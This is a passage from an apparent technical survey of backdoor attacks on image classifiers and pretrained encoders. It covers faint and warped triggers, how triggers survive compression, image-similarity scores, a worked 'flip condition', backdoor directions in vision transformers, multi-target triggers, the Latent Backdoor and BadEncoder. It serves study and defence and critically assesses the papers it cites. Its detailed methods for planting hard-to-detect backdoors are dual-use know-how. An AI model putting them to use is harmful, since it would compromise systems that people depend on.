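*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding anything to it. It moves the existing content by small distances that vary smoothly across the image, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched a little. The same warp serves as the trigger for every image. Nguyen and Tran assume the adversary controls the whole training process. Under this assumption, the attack reached an ASR of 99.55% on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.15%. At first the network learned pixel-level traces of the resampling instead of the warp. Nguyen and Tran corrected this by also training on images with other warps and their correct labels.

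They asked 40 people to tell triggered images from unaltered ones. The table gives the share of triggered images that people took for unaltered.

| Trigger | What it changes | Mistaken for unaltered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | Replaces the pixels in a small area | 8.7% |
| Blend | Averages a second image into the whole picture | 1.4% |
| Stripes | Adds a regular wave of light and dark | 2.7% |
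| Reflection | Adds a faint second scene, as a pane of glass does | 2.3% |
| Warp | Shifts the existing content slightly | 38.6% |

People missed the warp far more often than any other trigger, but they still recognised over 60% of the warped pictures. They missed the blend least often, even though Chen and colleagues had chosen blending to make triggers hard to notice. How noticeable a blend is depends largely on the pattern and the blend ratio, so this result does not apply to every blend.

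The reflection trigger is unusual because real photographs also contain reflections. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) bases the trigger on a mathematical model of how glass reflects light. In Nguyen and Tran's test, people spotted nearly all of these triggers but also wrongly suspected 13.1% of the unaltered pictures shown with them. A reviewer who rejected every photograph with a reflection would discard a lot of good data.

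Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to alternation between one pixel and the next. To add a frequency-domain trigger, the adversary strengthens or weakens some of these waves, which spreads the change over the whole picture. *Checkerboard* (2026) tests an extreme example, a faint pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

With image-specific triggers, a program generates a new pattern for each picture. In SSBA, for example, a neural network encodes a short text chosen by the adversary as slight changes to the pixels. The triggered pictures share no visible mark, so a reviewer can't find the trigger by looking for a repeated shape.

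### Compression and resizing

The traffic-sign firm probably stores its photographs as JPEG files and resizes them to fit the encoder, so a digital trigger has to survive both steps.

JPEG saves space by storing the finest wave patterns less accurately or dropping them, which weakens triggers made of fine detail. In *Checkerboard*, compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 (out of 100) reduced the ASR of the pixel-by-pixel pattern on CIFAR-10 to below 1%. A coarser version of the pattern still worked at the milder settings. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also found that common backdoor attacks performed poorly on compressed images. However, an attack designed to withstand compression kept almost its full ASR on CIFAR-10 at quality settings above 30.

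Other triggers are robust without special preparation, like the sunglasses and bandana in the tests by Wenger and colleagues. In *BackdoorIDS* (2026), the white-square trigger of BadEncoder, an attack on pretrained encoders, failed to activate only when the JPEG quality fell to 20. Compressing every incoming picture is therefore a poor general defence. It stops only some triggers, and heavy compression removes detail that the classifier needs.

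Resizing should have a similar effect, because shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels. If a trigger raises one pixel by 10 and lowers the next by 10, halving the picture's size cancels it. But a large patch or a smooth warp mostly survives. Nguyen and Tran photographed their warped images on a screen, which changes scale, focus and colour, and the ASR stayed near 100%.

### What similarity scores measure

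Tests with people are slow and expensive, so most papers describe a trigger's visibility with a score that compares the triggered image with the original. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over all pixel values:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher score means a smaller change. Blending random noise into an evenly grey picture at α = 0.2 gives about 25 dB. PSNR does not account for where the changes are. Suppose an adversary turns 1% of a black picture white. The MSE is 0.01 × 255², or about 650, and the PSNR is 20 dB. Brightening every pixel by 25.5 gives the same MSE and PSNR, even though it only makes the picture slightly lighter, while the first change leaves a glaring white spot.

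SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small regions of the two images and averages the results. For a region x of the original and the same region y of the triggered image,

SSIM = [(2·μ_x·μ_y + C₁)·(2·σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)·(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a region, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), and σ_xy measures how much the two regions get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes SSIM as closer to human perception than PSNR because it includes brightness, contrast and structure.

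SSIM can still miss changes that people see. Blending a region with flat grey of the same average brightness at α = 0.2 removes a fifth of its contrast, but its SSIM is 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8²), or 0.976, if the small constants are left out. A small patch also scores well, because most of the image does not change. In *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (2024), the BadNets patch has an SSIM of 99.9%, compared with 91.6% for a blend and 91.7% for WaNet. But in Nguyen and Tran's test, people were much better at spotting the patch than WaNet's warp.

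A third score, LPIPS, compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images, and a lower value means the images are more alike. It isn't conclusive either. Tajalli and colleagues found that scores for small patches often conflict. Small patches do well on measures that average over the picture but badly on a measure of the largest change to any one pixel.

Scores also depend on which images a paper measures. Some of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested use a fainter trigger in the training images than in the images later used to attack the trained model, as Chen and colleagues did, so the same attack can look faint or obvious. Triggers that are different for each image can also be obvious. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports an SSIM below 0.03 for Input-Aware, an attack of this kind, so hardly any of the original structure remained.

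Fainter triggers are usually less effective. *IU* (2026) tested triggers at several minimum PSNR levels and found that the ASR fell as the PSNR rose.

### Faint triggers in self-supervised encoders

Many pretrained encoders learn from images without labels, which is called self-supervised learning. In one common form, the training program makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it, flipping it or shifting its colours. It then adjusts the encoder F so that both copies get similar feature vectors:

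maximise s(F(A₁(x)), F(A₂(x)))

A₁ and A₂ are two random alterations, and s measures how similar two feature vectors are. The encoder learns to produce similar feature vectors for a stop sign even when an alteration makes it a little redder or moves it slightly off centre.

If a faint trigger resembles one of these alterations, the encoder gives a stop sign with the trigger nearly the same feature vector as an ordinary stop sign. The head then still returns "stop sign", so the attack fails.

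Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, prove a version of this argument. If an encoder gives all altered copies of a picture exactly the same features, no alteration from that set can work as a trigger. The proof almost follows from the definition. Real encoders meet the condition only approximately, and an adversary who controls the encoder can retrain it. Warping is also not one of the standard alterations, but Zhang and colleagues argue that an encoder's tolerance extends to small changes similar to those it was trained on. As evidence, they report that a model trained to distinguish warped pictures from pictures with the usual alterations performed poorly.

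They then compared triggers on encoders pretrained on one of two datasets, reusing each encoder for three classification tasks. For every trigger except the patch, they planted the backdoor with the BadEncoder method. The table gives averages over the six combinations of dataset and task, and its similarity scores come from the supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*. The last column comes from a separate test in which five trained people judged ImageNet pictures.

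| Trigger | ASR | SSIM | PSNR | Mistaken for unaltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 96.89% | 0.837 | 14.2 dB | 4.0% |
| WaNet (warp) | 10.93% | 0.776 | 14.4 dB | not tested |
| CTRL (faint pattern) | 29.32% | 0.902 | 32.4 dB | 31.2% |
| Kelvin (colour filter) | 25.90% | 0.497 | 16.2 dB | 12.8% |
| INACTIVE (Zhang and colleagues' trigger) | 99.09% | 0.976 | 41.1 dB | 50.6% |

The warp seems to have had no effect. Its ASR was about 10% on the two tasks with ten equally sized classes, and a useless trigger can reach about the same rate. Results for CTRL and the colour filter were less consistent. On traffic signs, CTRL's ASR was 97.95% with one encoder and 8.17% with the other.

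INACTIVE alters each picture with a small neural network, which the adversary trains together with the encoder. The training has three aims: triggered pictures should get features like those of the target class, their colours should differ from those that the usual alterations produce, and they should still look like the originals. The second aim is the new idea, and when Zhang and colleagues left it out, the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.58% to 67.84%. Without the third aim, the SSIM fell from 0.99 to 0.10.

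Faint triggers are therefore still possible with self-supervised training, but they require more work from the adversary. In this threat model, the adversary controls the encoder's weights and knows which augmentations its original training used. An attacker who can only add images to a pretraining dataset has neither advantage. Zhang and colleagues also got an ASR of 98.66% on an encoder that Google had pretrained on ImageNet, with an average SSIM of 0.987 and a PSNR of 34.6 dB. They tested six training methods, including CLIP, but not the DINO family.

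Some of the similarity scores call for caution. The warp's PSNR is within 0.4 dB of the patch's in all six combinations, which is odd because the two change an image so differently. Tajalli and colleagues, by contrast, found that WaNet had only a small effect on image-similarity measures. The versions of WaNet may differ, or something besides the warp may have affected the measurement. INACTIVE's PSNR ranged from 24.1 to 46.6 dB across datasets, so its average hides large differences.

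The test with people is better evidence that INACTIVE is hard to see. Participants were wrong about 49.5% of the triggered and unaltered pictures combined, roughly the error rate of guessing. The test also shows that SSIM is a poor predictor of what people notice. Participants were wrong in 4.9% of cases for a patch trigger with an SSIM of 0.87 and in 13.2% for another trigger with an SSIM of only 0.12, although the SSIM scores came from smaller pictures than the ones people saw. The test had only five participants, and the supplement notes that slight colour changes in INACTIVE's pictures can still reveal the trigger. Anyone who has the original file can also subtract it from the triggered one to find every altered pixel.

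## How does a trigger lead the network to the target class?

The head receives only the feature vector z, so a trigger can change the prediction only by changing z. Adding the trigger to an image changes its feature vector from z to z + d. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also models a triggered image's features as clean features plus a shift. Whether the head returns the target class for z + d depends on the size and direction of d and on the head's weights.

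### The condition for a flip

Take an image that really belongs to class c and that a linear head classifies correctly. Its score for c is w_c·z + b_c, and its score for the target class t is w_t·z + b_t. The first is larger than the second by the clean margin:

margin = (w_c − w_t)·z + b_c − b_t

The trigger adds w_c·d to the score for c and w_t·d to the score for t. The target class overtakes c when

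(w_t − w_c)·d > (w_c − w_t)·z + b_c − b_t

The left side is the amount by which the trigger raises the score of t relative to that of c, and the right side is the lead that c had over t without the trigger. With more than two classes, t must beat all the others, so there is one such condition for each other class.

Suppose the traffic-sign firm's encoder produces only three features. The first is high for stop signs (class c), the second is high for speed-limit signs (class t), and the third is zero for ordinary pictures of either. One stop sign has the features z = (2, 0.5, 0). The weights are w_c = (1, 0, 0) and w_t = (0, 1, 0), and both biases are zero. The scores for c and t are 2 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.5.

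| Case | d | w_t | Stop score | Speed-limit score | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | none | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | Stop |
| Trigger, nothing altered | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | Stop |
| Trigger, altered encoder | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | Speed limit |
| Trigger, altered head | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | 2 | 2.5 | Speed limit |

In the second row, the encoder responds to the trigger, but only in the third feature, which neither class uses. The adversary can make the trigger raise the speed-limit score in two ways. They can alter the encoder, as BadEncoder does, so that the trigger raises the second feature, which a clean head already uses to recognise speed-limit signs. Or they can leave the encoder unchanged and give the third feature a weight of 2 in the speed-limit score, as attacks on the last layer do. The third feature is zero for ordinary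 stop signs, so the altered head gives them the same scores as before and clean accuracy does not fall.

If d is zero, the left side of the condition is zero for any choice of weights. A head with several layers also gives the same output with or without the trigger, because z is the same in both cases. No head can therefore use a trigger that the encoder does not respond to, and an adversary who cannot alter the encoder has to find a trigger that the encoder already responds to.

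The condition also explains why many attacks work on some images and fail on others. Suppose the altered encoder produces only d = (0, 1, 0). The trigger then contributes 1 toward the target class, which is too little to flip the stop sign above but enough to flip a blurred one with a margin of 0.8. If d is about the same for every stop sign, the share that flips is the share with a margin below 1.

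An adversary who controls the head can shrink the margins by raising the target's bias. With b_t = 1, the first stop sign's margin falls to 0.5 and the weaker trigger is enough. But the head also misclassifies every clean stop sign whose margin was below 1, so a large increase in the bias would noticeably lower the clean accuracy. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) lists a higher target bias as one possible effect of planting a backdoor. The others are larger weights for the target class overall and changes to only some of those weights, as in the last row of the table.

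A trigger can also cause errors by hiding part of the picture. A sticker that covers the word "STOP" might give d = (−2, 0, 0), which lowers the stop score to zero and leaves the speed-limit score of 0.5 as the highest. In a classifier with many classes, however, the prediction would be whichever class had the second-highest score for that image. To get the same target every time, the adversary generally needs a trigger that also raises the target's score.

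### Unused and learned features

The altered head in the example works because ordinary images leave one feature unused. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves a general version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the inputs have D dimensions, the clean data occupy only s of them, and a linear classifier separates the clean classes with some margin. The classifier can then memorise at least D − s additional patterns without changing its answers on clean data. In the example, D is 3 and s is 2, so the classifier can memorise at least one additional pattern.

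The paper calls this number the memorization capacity. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) states that a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if the capacity for the adversary's triggers is above zero. The capacity can be zero even for simple classifiers, for example when clean data fill a solid convex region and leave no spare direction. In a real encoder, probably few features are exactly zero for all clean images, but a direction in which clean images barely vary should serve an adversary almost as well as one in which they don't vary at all.

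If the encoder also trains on the poisoned images, it can create a suitable feature. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how much this helps the adversary. Their classifier has a linear part and one additional feature, which they square. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The adversary shifts a share π of one class by a trigger of strength s (unrelated to the s above) and relabels it as the other class.

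They prove that if the additional feature does not respond to the trigger at all, training gives it a weight of exactly zero. The classifier is then purely linear. Its weights tilt towards the trigger by an amount proportional to π·s, and a triggered test image moves by s in the same direction, so the effect on its score depends on π·s². If the feature has adapted to the trigger, the effect depends on π·s⁴ instead. The trigger strength needed for a given ASR therefore changes with the poisoning rate as follows:

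- fixed features: s grows in proportion to π^(−1/2)
- learned features: s grows in proportion to π^(−1/4)

If an adversary poisons a hundredth as many images, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. In both cases clean accuracy falls in proportion to π², so the loss is tiny when π is small. Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks on artificial data and three small image datasets. The networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate.

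This result may not apply to frozen pretrained encoders, because the fixed feature in the theory points in a random direction, which almost certainly misses the trigger in a space with many dimensions. A pretrained encoder's features respond to edges, textures and colours, and some triggers contain many of these, which fits the large gap between triggers in Chen and colleagues' last-layer test. The theory also assumes that the learned feature matches the trigger perfectly, but in simulations where the feature had to be learned, the overlap was 60% to 95% of the maximum.

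### The backdoor region

A head with several layers has no single list of weights to put into the flip condition. A more general description uses regions of feature space, the space of all possible vectors z. The head divides this space into one region per class. The backdoor region is the part of the target class t's region where the trigger moves images of other classes, from z to z + d.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* uses the term "backdoor region" more loosely and at one point applies it to the target class's whole region. By that definition, the backdoor region would include the features of genuine speed-limit signs, and every clean classifier would have a backdoor region for every class.

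In the worked example, the altered encoder moves triggered stop signs across the boundary between the two regions without moving the boundary itself. The altered head moves the boundary instead. The original head returns "speed limit" when the second feature is larger than the first. The altered head returns it when the second feature plus twice the third is larger than the first, so its speed-limit region covers the place where the trigger had already put the stop signs. Head probing, a detection method, is used to look for target regions that have grown this way.

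*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* also tested how images enter the region, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch on 10% of the images. The researchers defined the backdoor direction as the average feature vector of triggered images minus the average for the same images without the trigger. They then moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

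According to the paper, multiplying the head's weights by this direction gives a large positive number for the target class and small numbers for the others, as the flip condition would suggest. The paper's curve shows only the target's probability, so it supports the claim about the target class better than the claim about the others. The paper also concludes that small steps along the direction are enough to flip a prediction, which seems too strong because the average image had to go more than a third of the way, and the images varied a lot in between.

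Under this definition, any change to the pixels that produces a similar d is enough to move an image into the region, even without the original trigger. This matters for attempts to remove a backdoor by removing its trigger.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, but many recent encoders, including DINOv3, have versions built as vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called a token. It also adds a class token, which starts out with no picture content. The network then passes all the tokens through a series of layers, each of which moves information between tokens and adds its results to their existing values. The final class token serves as z, the input to the head.

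Karayalçin and colleagues looked for the backdoor inside such networks, layer by layer. They took publicly available backdoored transformers with 12 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. For each layer they ran pairs of pictures through the network, one with the trigger and one without, and averaged the difference:

r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without trigger)

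They computed one version of r from the class token alone and another from all tokens. Then they intervened in three ways. They added r to the activations of clean images, subtracted it from those of triggered images, and changed the network's weights so that no layer could add anything in the direction r. The table covers the 33 models in which the original trigger had an ASR of at least 90%. Its columns on adding and subtracting use the version of r computed from all tokens.

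| Dataset | Models | ASR of the original trigger | Clean images sent to the target by adding r | Triggered images classified correctly after subtracting r | ASR after removing r from the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 96.5% | 70.6% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 39.5% | 15.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 51.9% | 1.3% |

Adding the vector r worked almost as well as the trigger. With the class token alone, adding r worked less well, sending 67.6% of clean images to the target class on average. Subtracting r repaired only about half of the triggered images. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the size of r, so better results may be possible.

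Removing r from the weights is the most convincing test, because adding a vector in a late layer might push images towards the target class without using the backdoor. After the removal, the ASR was below 5% for every attack except the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, whose ASR fell from 99.5% to 53.9% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Average clean accuracy over all 33 models fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

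However, average accuracy on 100 classes can hide the loss of an entire class. The supplement gives recall figures, apparently the share of genuine target-class pictures that the model still recognises. In the CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN patch at a 5% poisoning rate, recall fell from 90% to zero. For the BadNets patch it fell from 91% to 70%, and for the image-specific SSBA trigger from 89% to 74%. So in some of these models the removal took away both the backdoor and much of the ability to recognise the target class.

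The worked example suggests why. If the trigger moves images along a feature that the head doesn't need to classify clean images, such as the third, a defender can delete that feature without harm. If the trigger moves them along the second, deleting it also stops the head from recognising speed-limit signs. The directions found in the transformers were probably mixtures of both kinds of feature.

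Patch and blended triggers, which Karayalçin and colleagues call static because the same pattern always appears in the same place, behaved alike across the layers. For both, adding the vector for all tokens worked from the earliest layers, while adding the one for the class token had little effect until later layers. A patch appears in only a few squares of the picture, while a blended cartoon covers all of them. Each square contains a different piece of the cartoon, so the network has to recognise different things in different places before it can combine them.

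With fainter, distributed triggers (the warp of WaNet, the image-specific patterns of SSBA, and BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels), the direction reached the class token in earlier layers, around the fifth or sixth of 12 for SSBA. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to each square containing enough of the change for the network to detect it there. The pattern was much the same across datasets and poisoning rates. In a smaller test on two other transformer designs, the patch also reached the final representation later than the warp.

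The fainter triggers also resembled adversarial examples more closely. On CIFAR-100, Karayalçin and colleagues searched for tiny pixel changes that made the backdoored models misclassify clean images, without targeting a particular class. They compared the resulting change in the activations with r by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the seventh layer of a WaNet model, the average similarity was 0.72 for images that ended up in the target class and −0.18 for the rest. For a BadNets patch, it was 0.08 for both groups. A search limited to tiny changes can apparently happen to find the direction of a faint trigger, but not that of a conspicuous patch.

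All of this requires knowing the trigger, since r comes from pairs of pictures with and without it. The study is therefore good evidence about how backdoors work in these networks, but only indirectly useful to someone checking whether a downloaded encoder has a backdoor.

### One trigger, several targets

So far the trigger has had one target class, whatever the picture shows. Researchers call this an all-to-one backdoor. In an all-to-all backdoor, the target depends on the true class y. With K classes numbered from 0 to K − 1, the usual rule is

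target = (y + 1) mod K

which sends each class to the next and the last back to the first. Gu and colleagues' digit classifier was an early example.

All-to-all attacks are harder. Suppose the trigger has to turn stop signs into speed-limit signs, speed-limit signs into warning signs, and warning signs into stop signs. If it produced the same d for every picture, it would add a fixed amount to each class's score. To satisfy the flip condition, the amount for "speed limit" would have to be larger than the amount for "stop", the amount for "warning" larger than the amount for "speed limit", and the amount for "stop" larger than the amount for "warning", which is impossible. With a linear head, the encoder must therefore shift different classes in different directions in response to the same trigger.

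In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attack success rate (ASR) falls as the number of target classes grows. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger and divided the ten classes into groups, each with its own target. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the ASR was 87.8% for one target, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten.

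They found that the choice of targets affects the ASR. Their method groups classes with similar features, then gives each group a target far away in feature space, so that the features of triggered images overlap less with those of clean ones. This raised the ASR by up to 28%, with average gains of 6.7% on CIFAR-10, 16.4% on CIFAR-100 and 14.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Using several targets also makes a backdoor harder to counter with defences designed for a single target. All six defences that Wang and colleagues tried reduced the all-to-one ASR from 97.4% to about 12% or less. Against backdoors with more targets, however, the ASR stayed above 70% in half of the tests.

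### A separate trigger for each target

An adversary may want to choose the target class when using the backdoor. One way is to plant a different trigger for each target class, each with its own shift d. The model then contains several all-to-one backdoors. According to the theory of memorization capacity, an adversary can plant k such backdoors at once if the capacity is at least k.

*SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why an attacker might want a trigger for every class. An intruder has a backdoor that makes a company's face-recognition system identify them as an employee, Bob. If Bob leaves and the company deletes his records, the backdoor is useless. With a trigger for every employee, the intruder can have the system identify them as Alice instead.

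An attack that targets every class must keep its triggers from interfering with one another. Yin and colleagues assign each class a small block of the picture and one of the three colour channels, so the position and colour of a faint pattern determine the target. They argue mathematically that a faint trigger stops working when it moves to a block that does not overlap with the original one. However, they show only that the target's probability falls below 50%, which guarantees that the model won't predict the target only when there are two classes. Their attack requires access only to the training images, which they contrast with Marksman, an earlier attack whose trigger generator has to train together with the victim's model. *FFCBA* (2025) also targets every class, using clean-label poisoning.

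### Triggers that encode the class

If each class has its own trigger, the network has to learn each trigger from separate poisoned images, so attacking thousands of classes takes many poisoned images. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) reduced the number needed by giving similar classes similar triggers.

One attack uses a public pretrained model to compute the average feature vector of each class. It compresses each average to 30 numbers, then replaces each number with a 1 if it is above the midpoint of all classes and a 0 if it is below. This gives every class a 30-bit code, and related classes share many bits. The trigger displays the code, either as a patch of black and white squares or as coloured rectangles blended over the whole picture. What the network learns about a bit from a poisoned picture of one class also helps with every other class that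 has the same bit.

They tested this by training ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet, with 1,000 target classes. For comparison, they also gave each class an unrelated random pattern. The table shows the ASR averaged over all targets. The 2,000 images in the first row amount to only two per class.

| Poisoned images | Patch, code | Patch, random | Blend, code | Blend, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
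| 2,000 (0.16%) | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

The codes work clearly better than random patches when poisoned images are scarce. With 8,000 poisoned images, random patches did better, because 30 bits are too few to tell all 1,000 classes apart. Clean accuracy was the same as without a backdoor.

Another experiment tested whether poisoning one class makes attacks on other classes more effective. Schneider and colleagues put a single poisoned picture into each of 100 classes and varied the number of poisoned pictures in the other 900. As that number grew, the ASR on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. Random patterns did not have this effect. A firm that cares only about stop signs would therefore gain little by checking only the pictures with that label.

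The attack weakens with still more classes. With 12,000 poisoned images, the ASR was 99.73% for 2,000 classes, 91.75% for 4,000 and 47.31% for 6,000. The paper's abstract describes the last case as controlling a model with 6,000 classes, which overstates the result because the attack failed more than half the time. But the random patterns had almost no effect with 4,000 or 6,000 classes. Schneider and colleagues note that their triggers are visible and that they did not test pretrained models fine-tuned on poisoned data.

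### A programmable trigger for a pretrained encoder

The codes still require the adversary to know the list of classes when poisoning the data, but an adversary who publishes an encoder usually doesn't know what classes its users will choose. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, avoid this requirement by specifying the target class with a picture.

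Their adversary trains a second network, the generator, which turns any target picture x′ into a small patch. The adversary trains it together with the encoder F, while the original ImageNet head stays fixed. The training has two aims. Ordinary pictures should keep their labels, and a picture x with the patch for x′ should get the label of x′. Ideally, the encoder would give the patched picture the same features as the target picture:

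F(x with the patch for x′) ≈ F(x′)

The patch would supply the difference d = F(x′) − F(x) in the flip condition. Any head that recognises the target picture would then also assign the patched picture to the target class, even if someone trained it later for classes the adversary had never considered. The adversary needs a picture of the desired class only when using the backdoor.

On ImageNet, the patch produced the intended class, out of 1,000, in 50.27% of cases with a VGG16 encoder, 37.55% with ResNet50 and 31.04% with MobileNet-V2. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Ji and colleagues note that the attack can't be expected to exceed the model's ordinary accuracy (72.38% for VGG16), since the model must first recognise the target picture.

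They then froze the altered VGG16 encoder and trained a new head to distinguish five kinds of flower. Clean accuracy was 91.56%, compared with 91.70% for an unaltered encoder. The patch made the model predict the intended flower in 38.15% of cases. The test excluded pairs in which both pictures showed the same flower, and the same kind of patch succeeded in only 3.14% of cases on the clean model, so nearly all of the effect came from the backdoor. Fine-tuning the encoder along with the head raised accuracy to 95.24% and lowered the attack success rate to 18.20%.

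## Can a backdoored encoder pass its backdoor to classifiers built on it?

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when someone trains a new head on a backdoored network. They took a backdoored classifier of US street signs, apparently the version that gave signs with a yellow square a random wrong label, and adapted it to Swedish signs as an unsuspecting user might. They left the convolutional layers (the encoder) unchanged, raised the number of output classes from three to five, and trained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. For comparison, they did the same with a US network without a backdoor.

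| Swedish network built on | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger response amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger response amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weak form. With the encoder's weights unchanged, the trigger lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the network built on a clean encoder. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that responded only to the trigger, and the same neurons responded to it in the Swedish network. Multiplying the input weights of these neurons made the attack stronger but also lowered accuracy on clean images. The paper's abstract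 reports an average drop of 25%, which fits the version with these weights multiplied by 20, not the unamplified one. Accuracy on images with the trigger was 45.1% for that version and 70.2% for the network built on a clean encoder.

Gu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success in this experiment and did not measure whether triggered signs went to one chosen class. There is little reason to expect that they would. The Swedish training pictures contained no trigger, so the trigger neurons stayed almost inactive while the new head was learning, and training did not push their weights towards a particular class. In terms of the flip condition, the encoder still produced a shift d, but the adversary could not control how much d raised the score of any given class. To get a chosen class from a head that has not been trained yet, the adversary has to make the trigger produce features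 that the head will later learn to associate with that class.

### The Latent Backdoor

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes such an attack, called the Latent Backdoor. It ties the trigger to the output of an internal layer, whereas an ordinary backdoor ties it to an output label, which disappears when a user replaces the head. The target class doesn't have to be in the published network. It could be an employee whom a company adds to its face-recognition system months later.

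The adversary starts with an honest pretrained network and some pictures of the target class. They first train the network to tell these pictures from similar pictures of other classes, so that its internal layers extract features that suit the task. They then compute a pattern for the trigger, a small square in the corner of the picture, that brings the features of any picture closer to those of the target class. Next, they adjust the network's weights to minimise

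ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·D(F_K(T(x)), φ)

The first part is the ordinary classification loss on clean pictures. In the second part, F_K(T(x)) is the output of internal layer K for a triggered picture, φ is the typical output of that layer for the target class, and D measures the distance between the two. The constant λ balances the two parts. Finally, the adversary puts the original output layer back, so the published network has no output for the target class.

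Suppose a user freezes the network up to layer K or beyond and trains the remaining layers on pictures that include the target class. These layers receive nearly the same input for a triggered picture as for a genuine picture of the target class, so they should give the same prediction. Yao and colleagues present this as a lemma, but their proof is informal and assumes that the difference between the two inputs is too small to affect the prediction.

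The attack was tested on four tasks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the adversary had 3 to 50 pictures of the target class and when the adversary had only one.

| New task | Frozen layers | ASR, several target pictures | ASR, one target picture | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy, honest encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits 5 to 9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
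| US traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces of 65 people | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises of 520 people | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The clean accuracies in the table are from the tests with several target pictures. Yao and colleagues describe them as comparable to those of an honest encoder. This is true of three tasks, but the face classifier's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. The original networks recognised digits from 0 to 4, German traffic signs and, for the last two tasks, faces. Because irises look so different from faces, the adversary also needed iris pictures of people other than the target.

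For the digits, Yao and colleagues measured the ASR by adding the trigger to digits from 0 to 4, which are not among the new classifier's classes, so real pictures of the target class can't inflate the ASR. However, they do not report how often a classifier built on a clean encoder would assign the same triggered pictures to the target class. By chance alone, this might happen one time in five.

In a more realistic version of the traffic-sign test, the adversary used phone photographs of US stop signs as its pictures of the target class. The ASR was again 100%, but only 67.1% when the adversary used a single photograph. The adversary can also plant several backdoors in the hope that someone's classifier will include one of the targets as a class. When Yao and colleagues did this with politicians' faces, the ASR stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

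The adversary cannot use an arbitrary trigger pattern, because the ASR on traffic signs stayed below 20% with randomly generated patterns. The adversary also has to guess which layers the user will freeze, because retraining any layer before the one tied to the trigger reduced the ASR to zero in the face task. Yao and colleagues argue that this guess is fairly safe, since publishers usually recommend which layers to freeze, and the Google and Facebook tutorials of the time suggested training only the last one. The attack also failed on Jin and colleagues' lymph-node images.

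### BadEncoder

The Latent Backdoor needs labelled pictures of other classes as well as of the target. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, attack the encoder directly and need far less. Their adversary has a clean encoder f, a collection of unlabelled pictures x, and at least one picture r of the target class, called the reference image. For the traffic-sign firm, r could be a photograph of a speed-limit sign from the web. The adversary copies f and trains the copy, f′, to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

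L = L₀ + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂

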